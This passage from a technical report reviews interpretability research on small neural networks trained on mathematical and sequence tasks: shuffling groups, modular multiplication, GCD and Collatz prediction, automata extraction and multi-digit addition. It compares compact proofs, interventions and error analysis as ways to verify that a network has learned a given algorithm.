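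Stander and colleagues could not find the matrix multiplication in their own networks, and they argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well. The match between scores and traces is one example. For both the triangle matrices and the 4 × 4 matrices described above, the trace is the number of cards that a shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. A candidate's trace therefore depends only on how many cards it and the right answer send to the same place. A network that counts these agreements card by card gets the same scores without multiplying any matrices.

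### What both had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that each team had seen part of the structure. The numbers that a unit gives to the five places come from the five points in four-dimensional space. Each number is the position of one point's projection, or shadow, on a line through that space. In the cleanest networks, all the units that use the same points share one line. Shuffles in the same coset get the same number because they send a place to the same point, and the matrices matter because they move the points.

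With a shared line, the network needs only one unit for each possible move of one card, so nine units are enough for three cards. Each unit's output counts against every answer that includes its move. Suppose places 1, 2 and 3 have the numbers 1, 0 and −1, and the network has to swap places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3. The right answer moves the card in place 1 to place 3, the one in place 2 to place 1 and the one in place 3 to place 2. The units for these three moves all output 0, so the right answer gets no penalty. Of the five wrong answers, two get a penalty of 1 and three get a penalty of 2. Other inputs give the same six penalties, attached to different answers, so the right answer's penalty is always 1 lower than the next lowest.

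Neither earlier reading explained this. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU layer as a black box. Stander and colleagues had not worked out which numbers the cosets should get, or how strongly each unit should count against each answer, and many choices that fit their description would make a bad network. The new reading also explains why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one of S5's two representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The more common one needs 5 points, and so 25 units, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 units.

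### Turning a reading into a proof

Wu and colleagues checked their reading with a compact proof. The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on an easier task. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, and copy whichever number gets the most. Trying all 16.8 million inputs gives the true accuracy, which averages 99.92%. Gross and colleagues showed that, for networks of this design, they could prove a lower bound on accuracy by checking only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This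 took roughly four million times less computation than trying every input and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that relied more heavily on the reading took about a sixteenth as much computation as the first proof, but guaranteed only 70.2%.

The guarantee drops because the proof must use the worst case for everything the reading leaves out. Each matrix in the network contains small irregularities whose effects mostly do not accumulate in practice. Without an explanation of why, the proof must allow for the case in which they all push towards a wrong answer. In one attempt, the error in this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

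For the shuffling networks, Wu and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that does exactly what the reading describes, using the points and the line found in the real network's weights.
2. Work out the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's score lies above the best wrong one. The margin is the same for every pair of shuffles, so running the network once is enough.
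3. For each pair, calculate a limit on the distance between the two networks, meaning the most by which the real one could raise a wrong answer and lower the right one.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the distance. The real network must be right on all of these, so their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

For example, if the right answer leads by a margin of 10 in the idealised network, and the distance to the real network is at most 7, the right answer must still lead by at least 3 in the real network. If the distance could be 12, the proof counts the pair as a failure, even though the network may well get it right. The guarantee holds even if the reading is wrong. A wrong reading produces an idealised network that has a small margin or is far from the real one, which lowers the guarantee, so nobody can inflate it by proposing a flattering reading.

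Wu and colleagues ran the method on 100 networks trained on S5. Trying all 14,400 input pairs took 2.20 seconds per network and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. A proof built on the coset reading guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. A proof built on the new reading took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% on average, with about half the networks close to 100% and the rest at 0%. In many of the failures, the units did not share one line, or the units for some pairs of points were missing. The 55 networks with neither fault had a mean guarantee of 91.7%.

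There is some justification for excluding the inconvenient cases, because both faults are visible in the weights. Networks whose units did not share a line also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck in a poorer solution. Still, the reading covers only about half of the networks. The 0% for the coset reading is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal description into a proof, and they accept that they may have assumed the worst more often than necessary.

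### Why interventions were not enough

A more common way to check a reading is to change the network on purpose, which researchers call a causal intervention, and see whether its performance changes as predicted. Stander and colleagues had made several such changes, and all the results fitted the coset reading. They thought it especially telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. This would be expected if the units detect mismatches, but the matrix reading gave no reason to expect it.

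Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and 0 on its own. There are therefore no useful cosets to sort the numbers into, so the coset reading cannot hold. The results followed the same pattern, as these mean accuracies show.

| Change to the network | Shuffles of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
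|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effect of the absolute value turned out to have a more mundane explanation. ReLU(*x*) is half of *x* plus half of |*x*|. When the network adds up its units, the *x* halves cancel and only the |*x*| halves remain. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the network's scores, which lowers the loss if the network already gets nearly everything right.

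Interventions are therefore better at ruling readings out than at confirming them. A reading is probably wrong if the network still works after a change that the reading says should break it. But if the network breaks as predicted, that is only weak evidence for the reading unless a rival reading predicted a different result. Compact proofs are better at confirming readings, since a tight guarantee is strong evidence for a reading, while a loose one may only mean that the proof was clumsy.

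It helps to try a method first on networks whose procedure is known. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers for each procedure and could tell the six procedures apart by comparing the networks' internal activity. Their method compares networks without describing any of them, so it cannot confirm a reading, but it could help show whether a reading of one network also applies to another.

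### Multiplication in the wrong order

Listing the numbers in an unhelpful order can mislead researchers before they have proposed any algorithm. Networks that add need only a few frequencies, but multiplication seemed to need a different kind of algorithm. Nguyen recounts that Doshi and colleagues (2024) derived a solution on paper that used every frequency, and Furuta and colleagues (2024) then found all the frequencies in trained transformers.

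Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, using the settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. Before looking for waves, Nguyen reordered the numbers by the powers of 3, which modulo 113 run 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on through all 112 non-zero numbers before returning to 1. A number's place in this list, counting from 0, is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their places. For example, 9 is at place 2 and 27 at place 3, and their product modulo 113 is 17, at place 5.

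The weights were unchanged, but four frequencies stood out in the new order where none had before. Of the 512 ReLU units, 496 had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Networks for ten primes between 59 and 113 used four to seven frequencies. With the modulus fixed at 113, the mechanism appeared in about 80% of seeds.

These networks never see the numbers in any order, so in hindsight it was odd to examine them in the usual order. The earlier measurements were correct, but they reflected how people number things as much as anything in the network.

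Nguyen's own reading needs more checking, though. The patterns are good evidence that the network turns multiplication into addition. But Nguyen also describes that addition as the Clock, which the patterns cannot establish, given the dispute over whether networks use the Clock at all. Nguyen reports no interventions and no guaranteed accuracy, and does not explain what the remaining 20% or so of seeds learned.

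### Networks too small to be this hard

All these tasks come from well-studied mathematics, which makes the networks much easier to read. Wu and colleagues could look up the subgroups and representations of S5 before they examined a network. *AlgZoo*, a collection of models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, gives an idea of how much researchers can understand without that help. The models have between 8 and 1,408 weights and do simple jobs, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

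ARC wants an explanation of a model to let someone estimate the model's accuracy from its weights, at least as precisely as testing random inputs would with the same amount of computation. For a model with 10 weights that handles lists of two numbers, ARC calculated from the weights that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to get that figure. For the model with 32 weights, which handles lists of three, the estimate roughly matched random testing.

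The next model ARC studied closely has 432 weights, takes in ten numbers one at a time and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could work out what 5 of its 16 units do, while the other 11 are mostly more densely connected. The 5 units track different versions of the largest number so far, some of which leave out one recent number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but could not match most of the trained units to the handmade ones. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained model's accuracy as efficiently as random testing does.

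ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding. It counts, in bits, every surprising fact about the weights that someone has to check, and the total should be no more than the amount of selection that training did. This rules out passing off a huge list of separate checks as an explanation. The account of the 10-weight model comes to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly low enough.

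Researchers have made some progress on estimates that aim to be right on average and so need not assume the worst. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes how to calculate a wide network's expected loss from its weights more efficiently than by testing it on random inputs. The method works for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything, so it is unclear how much it will help with trained ones.

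### What a claimed reading should have to show

A reading should cover every step from the input to the scores. The two older accounts of the shuffling networks described individual units fairly well but did not explain how the units combine to produce an answer. Researchers should also use tests that a rival reading would fail. A good way to check whether a test meets this standard is to run it on a network that cannot be using the proposed algorithm, as Wu and colleagues did. Researchers should report how many training runs fit the reading, since any single network may be unusual.

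The best evidence that a network has found a correct algorithm is a compact proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. Testing every input, where possible, establishes the accuracy but doesn't explain it. Of the 100 shuffling networks, 45 had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%. Even with such a guarantee, another description might fit the same weights, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR. Requiring a proof this tight is probably too strict for larger networks, because worst-case errors accumulate even when the reading is good. An estimate from the weights that does as well as random testing would be a reasonable substitute, although ARC had not achieved this for a network with 432 weights.

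To support a claim that a model relies on a shortcut, a reading only has to predict particular inputs on which the model will fail, and anyone can then try those inputs.

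## Number theory models explained from their answers alone

Charton inferred the three rules for networks computing greatest common divisors from the networks' inputs and outputs alone. Charton and a colleague later did much the same for a harder function.

### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 12 and 18 it is 6. The textbook method, Euclid's algorithm, divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. Charton's networks had to learn their own method from examples. They trained on pairs of numbers up to a million, which they read digit by digit. Charton also varied the base, which is the number of different digits used to write numbers (ten in base 10, only 0 and 1 in base 2).

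These are the three rules:

1. The network gives the same answer to all pairs with the same greatest common divisor. This held for about 99.9% of pairs.
2. It is right only if the true answer is a product of primes that divide the base.
3. Otherwise, it gives the largest answer it can get right that divides the true one.

The network therefore behaves as if it had a list of divisors and always picked the largest one that divides both inputs. In base 10, the list up to 100 is 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The greatest common divisor of 482,715 and 619,320 is 15, which is not on the list. The largest number on the list that divides both is 5, so the network should answer 5. By the same reasoning, it should answer 10 when the correct answer is 30, and 1 when the correct answer is 7.

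The list depends on the base because a number's last digits reveal some of its divisors and not others. In base 10, a number is divisible by 5 if it ends in 0 or 5, and by 25 if it ends in 00, 25, 50 or 75, but divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. In base 2, each zero at the end adds a factor of 2. For example, 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100, which end in three and two zeros, and the smaller count gives the right answer, 2 × 2 = 4. But 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110, and since 111 has no zeros at the end, the network outputs 1 instead of 7.

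Charton inferred from the answers that the networks test divisibility by checking a number's last digits. The evidence for this is good in large bases. In base 210, the last two digits show whether a number is divisible by 4 but not whether it is divisible by 8, and the network learned to recognize only divisibility by 4. In base 10, however, the network learned to recognize divisibility by 16, which requires checking four digits, so the number of digits a network can use seems to vary.

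### Two scores for the same network

Charton gave each network two scores. One is the share of random pairs it gets right. The other is the number of divisors from 1 to 100 it gets right, on a stratified test with about 1,000 pairs for each divisor. The last column of the table shows the share of random pairs the network would get right if it followed the rules exactly.

| Base | Random pairs right | Divisors right, out of 100 | Random pairs right, according to the rules |
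|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 | 81.1% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 | 84.3% |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 | 94.6% |
| 31 | 61.3% | 2 | 60.9% |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 | 96.7% |

The two scores differ so much because most random pairs have a small greatest common divisor. The probability that it equals *k* is 6/(π²*k*²). For *k* = 1 this is about 60.8%, so a network that always answers 1 gets about 61% of random pairs right. The base-31 network almost always answers 1, since 31 is prime and the only other divisor it learned is 31.

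The last column is the sum of the same formula over each network's list. The close match is strong evidence for the rules, because each base has a different list. Charton's appendix predicts 88.6% for base 10, but its formula combines the contributions of 2 and 5 incorrectly.

Making the networks bigger barely helped. In base 30, a network with about 300,000 weights scored 93.3% on random pairs and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. Longer training sometimes helped in large bases. A base-1000 network got 13 divisors right, then seemed to stop learning for about 100 rounds of 300,000 examples each. It then learned to recognise multiples of 3 within a few rounds, and soon got 22 divisors right. Charton compares this to grokking, although the network always trained on new examples and so had no training set to memorise.

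### Changing the training examples

The choice of training examples made a much bigger difference. When Charton drew numbers evenly between 1 and a million, 90% of them were above 100,000, so the training examples almost never included an easy case such as 6 and 9. Charton then made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. The count in base 10 rose from 13 to 48, and the best network, in base 2401, reached 73. That network still followed the rules, with a longer list. Among other errors, it answered 1 when the correct answer was any prime from 29 to 97, and 7 when it was 49.

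Charton next made large answers more common as well, with frequencies proportional to 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*². In base 1000, this raised the count from 71 to 91, the new best, but lowered accuracy on random pairs from 99.1% to 97.9%, so neither score alone was enough to judge the change.

The explanation failed when Charton made all answers from 1 to 100 equally common in training. A base-10 network still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for each group kept changing. For pairs with no listed divisor above 1 in common, it answered 1 at one check, mostly 19 at the next and 73 at the one after. Its accuracy on random pairs went from 81% to 6% to 4%, while the number of divisors it got right hardly changed. Ordinary training favors the smallest right answer in each group because it is also the most common, but making all answers equally common removes that advantage.

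In base 1000, the network no longer gave even a fixed answer for each group. At one point, it gave 18 different answers to pairs in the group for 1. It later got 95 of the 100 divisors right, more than any network that followed the rules, but when the greatest common divisor was 1, it was right only 43% of the time. Because of that weakness and smaller ones for 2 and 3, it can have been right on at most about 60% of random pairs, no better than always answering 1.

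The base-10 rule counts as a shortcut under the definition used here if the goal is to compute greatest common divisors in general. It does well on random pairs but fails whenever the true answer is a multiple of 3. Charton describes the method as a sieve that would eventually learn every divisor, one prime at a time. That may be right, but the networks in the experiments had not yet learned every divisor.

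### Long Collatz steps

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, applied the same approach to a function with millions of possible answers, compared with only 100 for greatest common divisors between 1 and 100. The function is based on the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. Their networks had to predict the result of a long step, which starts from an odd number and has two loops. The first loop applies the odd rule until the result is even, and the second halves until the result is odd. For example, 11 goes to 17 and 26 in the first loop and to 13 in the second, so the loops have lengths 2 and 1.

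Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each, with starting numbers up to a trillion. The best, in bases 16, 24 and 32, got 99.7% of test cases right. Odd bases were much harder, and the base-3 network got only 25%.

Accuracy rose in jumps, and it paused at the same levels in every base. The researchers sorted the test numbers by their last binary digits and found that a network was right on nearly all numbers with certain endings and almost never on the rest. The networks learned these endings in the same order. The first four account for the first few levels:

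| Binary ending | Length of first loop | Length of second loop | Share of odd numbers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% | 56.25% |

The base-11 network, for example, had learned the first two endings and scored 37%. Endings matter because they determine the loop lengths. The first loop is as long as the run of 1s at the end of the number in binary. Less obviously, the second loop's length also depends only on the last binary digits. Charton and Narayanan proved this after noticing the pattern in the networks' answers. Charton notes in *Mathematical Discovery*, the slides for a talk on this work, that the theorem is related to a result from 2006.

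### Errors with the wrong loop length

The errors were just as regular. A long step always ends on an odd number, yet a quarter of the base-27 network's answers were even. If the network had chosen between odd and even at random, half of its wrong answers would have been even, but 88% were. The researchers therefore divided each wrong answer by the right one, and about three-quarters of the results were exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of 2.

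Some errors occur when a network stops halving too soon. When the first loop has length 1, the base-27 network had learned second loops of up to three halvings. Starting from 53, the first loop has length 1 and gives 80, and the second loop should halve four times, giving 40, 20, 10 and 5. A network that halves only three times will answer 10, twice the right answer. If the first loop is longer than any the network has learned, the network usually answers as if the first loop had the longest length it has learned and the second had length 1.

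Charton and Narayanan report that in over 90% of failures the network did the correct calculation with the wrong loop lengths. In even bases, however, the arithmetic is only approximately correct. Of the base-26 network's 10,675 errors, only 328 were the right answer times an exact power of 2, and about 6,000 more were very close to such a multiple. An odd number in an even base must end in an odd digit, and the network nearly always ended its answers with one, even when the shortened calculation gave an even number. The wrong loop lengths still explain most of these errors.

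They conclude that the loops are the hard part and the arithmetic is easy. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) seems consistent with this but provides little evidence about why odd bases are hard, because all six bases it tested were even. Its networks, trained on a single Collatz step, which has no loops, reached full accuracy in every base, although base 8 needed about 15 times as many training numbers as base 6. Charton and Narayanan's networks had also scored above 95% on the long step in those six bases.

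### Is the Collatz rule a shortcut?

Charton and Narayanan argue that their networks "do not rely on shortcuts or shallow statistical properties of the task". The networks do use real properties of the Collatz sequence, but a rule can use real mathematics and still be a shortcut by the definition used here. The four-divisor test for primes, for example, uses a correct method but stops too early.

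Similarly, the base-24 network scored 99.7% but was never right when the first loop had length 11 or more, which happens for one odd number in 1,024. For anyone who needs the function for all odd numbers, it has learned a shortcut. The base-27 network is better described as unfinished, because it fails 29% of the ordinary test.

Charton and Narayanan accept that no network learned a general algorithm, and they point out that ordinary software also has limits, such as a maximum size for whole numbers. But programmers know that limit in advance, and it affects only larger numbers. The base-24 network's failures are spread throughout its training range, and nobody knew where they were until the researchers analysed its errors.

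The analysis also suggests fixing the errors by training on more numbers with long loops. When Charton and Narayanan made first loops of every length from 1 to 16 equally common, the base-24 network's score rose to 100.0% after rounding. But the same change reduced every odd-base network's score to about 1% or less. So training a model on more of the inputs it gets wrong does not always help.

### What the method needs

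*A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) calls Charton's approach a promising direction for other applications. The approach probably works best in mathematics, though, because the researcher has to recognise the pattern in the answers. Number theory explains why a base-10 network would learn 16 and 25 but not 3, but there is no comparable theory for recognising cows in photographs.

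The researcher also has to choose the inputs. Among 100,000 random pairs of integers, only about six have a greatest common divisor of 97, which is too few to establish how a network handles such pairs.

Finally, explaining a model from its answers alone requires those answers to be consistent. The networks in *Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) gave answers closer to educated guesses. They had to classify numbers as squarefree or not, where squarefree means no square above 1 divides the number. Their only input was the number's remainders after division by the first 100 primes, which makes squares hard to detect. About 61% of numbers are squarefree, and the networks were right about 71% of the time.

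Lowry-Duda first suspected that the networks were reconstructing each number from its remainders, but networks trained to do parts of that reconstruction failed. A simpler test led to the explanation: a network given only the remainders after division by 2 and 3 still scored 70.1%. Squarefree numbers are twice as likely to be odd as even, so classifying every odd number as squarefree and every even number as not squarefree is correct 70.3% of the time.

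Guessing by whether a number is odd or even nearly matches the overall score, but not the accuracy on each type of number. That method would recognise about 67% of squarefree numbers and 76% of the others, while the network whose answers Lowry-Duda tabulated recognised 78% and 59%. The network presumably used other small primes too, as Lowry-Duda suggests, but nobody has written down its exact rule.

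Lowry-Duda's networks also could not predict whether a squarefree number has an even or odd number of prime factors. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, has since proved that, under certain assumptions, several standard training methods fail at this task when the numbers are large enough. The networks had probably learned no rule for it.

Even rules that perfectly describe a network's answers do not show how it computes them. Charton and Narayanan do not know how their networks work out the binary endings of numbers written in odd bases. Networks they trained to convert numbers from odd bases to binary or other even bases got almost every answer wrong.

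Correct answers also don't show that a network follows the obvious formula. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find a chosen digit of a number in a chosen base, and the transformers were right 99.83% of the time. The textbook formula divides the number by a power of the base, drops the fraction and takes a remainder. Darade and Thorat could read the results of the formula's intermediate steps from the network's activity at the position that holds the requested digit's place. But when they replaced what the output received from that position with what it would have received for a different number or base, the answer never changed. It changed only when the replacement came from a different digit place. The output took the requested digit's place from that position, but not the intermediate results.

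## Sequence and graph tasks where the right procedure is known

Computer scientists have standard procedures for many tasks, such as checking that brackets match, adding long numbers and finding the shortest route through a road network. Neural networks trained on these tasks often learn different procedures. Because researchers know the standard procedure, they can compare it with the learned one and work out which inputs the network will get wrong.

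### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts the string if it finishes in one of a designated set of states. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s (parity) needs only two states, odd and even, and switches between them at every 1.

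A recurrent neural network also reads one symbol at a time, but its state is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) developed a way to search for a small automaton that gives the same answers as a trained network.

Their program keeps two guesses about the network, each an automaton. The first comes from L*, a 1987 method that learns an automaton from whether particular strings are accepted and from a counterexample whenever its current automaton is wrong. The program runs the network on a string to see whether it is accepted. To find counterexamples, the program makes the second guess by sorting the network's internal states into groups and treating each group as one state. At first, all the network's states are in one group.

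The program then looks for a string on which the two guesses disagree, and runs the network on it. If the automaton from L* was wrong, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to build a better automaton. If the grouping was wrong, it had combined two internal states that behave differently, so the program splits the group. This continues until the guesses agree or time runs out. Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the automaton differ, but agreement between the guesses does not prove that either matches the network.

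The method extracted the correct automaton from a trained network in under two seconds for each of seven simple, standard test languages. It also revealed faults in the three networks in this table, even though they had scored 100% on their training strings and on 2,000 test strings.

| What the network should accept | Training strings | String it wrongly accepted | What is wrong with the string | Time to find it |
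|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 25.net | It has no @ | 1.6 seconds |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats and letters allowed | 20,000 | aca11 | It has no 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 85.4 seconds |
| Lists in square brackets, without nesting | 20,000 | [S, | It never closes | 8.6 seconds |

Testing the email network on random strings for 400 seconds found no new counterexamples. The held-out test had also failed to reveal the fault, because its strings came from the same source as the training strings.

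For the digits network, L* proposed exactly the intended seven-state automaton after 9.5 seconds. Anyone who had stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned the intended rule, but the program kept searching and found the counterexample aca11. At the 400-second limit, the extracted automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string, but the program still had not established that the two were equivalent.

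Brackets are harder because no finite automaton can check nesting of unlimited depth. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on strings of letters and round brackets. Each counterexample led L* to an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, up to eight levels. When random strings replaced the program's search, L* reached only two levels for one network and three for the other. One network also accepted a string with unbalanced brackets, despite a perfect score on about 44,700 training strings.

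The method is better at finding faults than at explaining them. Weiss and colleagues showed that the email network had learned a wrong rule, but nobody knows what that rule was. For this network, the method produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random guessing. The researchers suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

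### Fewer steps than symbols

A transformer processes all the symbols of a string together, in a fixed number of layers. It would need about 100 layers to imitate an automaton one step at a time on a string of 100 symbols, and most transformers have far fewer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can get exactly the same answers with many fewer layers.

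One way is to combine symbols before working out any states. Each symbol changes the automaton's state in a fixed way, so a layer can merge the changes from two neighbouring symbols into one. The next layer merges two of these into a single change for four symbols, and so on, so seven rounds are enough for 128 symbols. This works for every finite automaton.

Some automata need even fewer layers. For parity, attention can count all the 1s at once, and the simple units that follow can look up whether the count is odd. Or consider a robot that moves left or right along a row of squares with a wall at each end, and stays put if it tries to move through a wall. Adding up all its moves can give the wrong position, since moves into a wall have no effect. But once the robot is at a wall, its earlier moves no longer matter, so a transformer can find the last time the robot was at a wall and add up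 only the moves since then. Two layers are enough, however long the row or the list of moves.

Liu and colleagues also proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for any automaton that breaks down into counters and memory cells. Tracking shuffles of five cards does not break down this way, and the number of layers it needs must grow with the length of the input, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different are the same. Researchers still use this kind of algebra to classify tasks, as in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026).

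Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. This differs from the meaning used so far, since a shortcut in their sense may be right on every input, and would then be an unfamiliar correct algorithm. To avoid confusion, this report calls such solutions shallow.

To test whether training finds the shallow solutions that have been proved to exist, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new strings. Parity needed two layers and shuffles of five cards needed 13. Many runs did much worse than the best. With eight layers, the best parity network scored 99.7%, but the median was 84.9%.

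The trained networks had weaknesses that the solutions in the proofs did not. Liu and colleagues trained networks to compute parity on strings of 40 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on strings with other proportions of 1s. Accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from half. A recurrent network made no errors on the same strings.

The likely reason is that the transformers counted the 1s and had learned whether a count was odd or even only for counts they had often seen. In training, nearly all the full strings had between 10 and 30 1s. Fewer than one in a billion random 40-symbol strings have 38 or more, so the transformers had almost certainly never seen such a string. When Liu and colleagues sorted the test strings by number of 1s, accuracy was lower for counts that were rare in training.

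The networks did worse on low counts than on equally rare high ones, so rarity alone could not explain their errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had also linked the count to the position in the string. In training, low counts appeared mostly near the start, but in these tests they could appear anywhere. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training made the networks much better at low counts, which supports this explanation.

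A procedure that counts and then looks up the answer is correct if its table covers every count, but is a shortcut in the usual sense if the table has gaps. The evidence for this reading is mostly behavioural, because Liu and colleagues did not trace the counting through the parity network's weights. For the robot task, they did find attention heads that picked out the times when the robot was at a wall and ignored everything earlier, as the two-layer solution would.

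They also found a fix, which was to train transformers to write down the state after each symbol and to bias their attention towards recent symbols. These networks learned the step-by-step procedure and stayed accurate on strings with unusual proportions of 1s and on strings about three times as long as those in training. Without the bias, writing down the states made no difference on longer strings. The fix is also slower than the shallow solution, because the network again has to take one step per symbol.

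### Two ways to follow a series of shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked more closely at which shallow solution a transformer learns. They trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each shuffle in a series of 100. Most of the models were versions of Pythia, a family of small open models already trained to predict ordinary text.

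The researchers first worked out what activity several possible procedures would produce inside a model. They then ran a model on a series with its first shuffle changed. At one layer, they replaced the model's activity at the first few positions with its activity from the original series, and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model merges neighbouring shuffles, information about the first shuffle moves along the series in jumps that double with each layer, so restoring the answer should require replacing about twice as many positions at each successive layer. They also trained simple classifiers to detect the current order, or its parity, from the activity at each layer.

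They found two procedures. In the associative algorithm, the model merges neighbouring shuffles, then pairs of pairs, as in Liu and colleagues' general solution. In what they call the parity-associative algorithm, the model first works out the parity of the whole series. A shuffle is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, and the parity of a series depends only on how many of its shuffles are odd. The model can work this out in a few early layers, the same way it would count 1s. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. The model then merges shuffles to narrow these down to one.

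Models of the second kind had attention heads in early layers that attended to the odd shuffles, but the researchers found no such heads in the first kind. For three objects, the second kind also arranged the six possible orders like the corners of a triangular prism, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of the series they had trained on, and then accuracy dropped steeply. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer series. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full answer wrong. Parity itself does not seem to be the problem, since it is true of every series and cannot mislead the model. The weak part is how the model works out the rest of the answer, and Li and colleagues found signs that this part is brittle and differs from run to run.

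Which of the two algorithms a model learned depended on its architecture and earlier training, and hardly at all on its size. Models with the GPT-2 architecture split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had first trained on text. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had trained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. For some models, changing only the order of the training examples changed which algorithm they learned.

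Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity later learned the parity-associative algorithm, including Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models first trained on artificial documents, in which some shuffles tended to appear together, always learned the associative algorithm. Random documents had no effect, so the structure of the documents must have mattered.

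These accounts are less complete than those of modular addition. Li and colleagues say that the signs they looked for are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient. Their experiments give good evidence against both step-by-step simulation and working out the whole answer in a few layers. It is less certain that the models follow either algorithm in detail. The researchers left open whether language models track events in ordinary text the same way.

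### Carries that go too far

People are taught to add long numbers from the right, so that they know each carry before they need it. A transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the first digit first, even though that digit may depend on a carry from the columns to its right. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied how a small one-layer transformer trained only to add five-digit numbers handles this.

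For most digits of the answer, the network combines information from three columns. One attention head gets the sum of the digit's own column. Another classifies the sum of the next column to the right as 10 or more (which produces a carry), exactly 9, or lower. A third detects whether the column after that produces a carry. The network adds 1 to the digit if the next column produces a carry, or if the next column sums to 9 and the one after it produces a carry.

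The rule handles 45 + 55, where the carry from the units passes through the tens. It fails on 445 + 555 because the carry has to pass through two columns that sum to 9.

| Digit of the answer | Sum of its own column | Next column to the right | Column after that | Digit the rule gives | Right digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | none | 0 | 0 |
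| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The answer should be 1,000, but the rule gives 0 because the carry starts in the units, three columns from the thousands, and the rule only uses digits up to two columns away.

The longest such chain in a sum of two five-digit numbers starts in the units column and passes through the other four, as in 44,445 + 55,555. Two random digits add up to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1, so the full chain has probability 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 22,000. A held-out test of 10,000 random sums would contain no such chain about 64% of the time.

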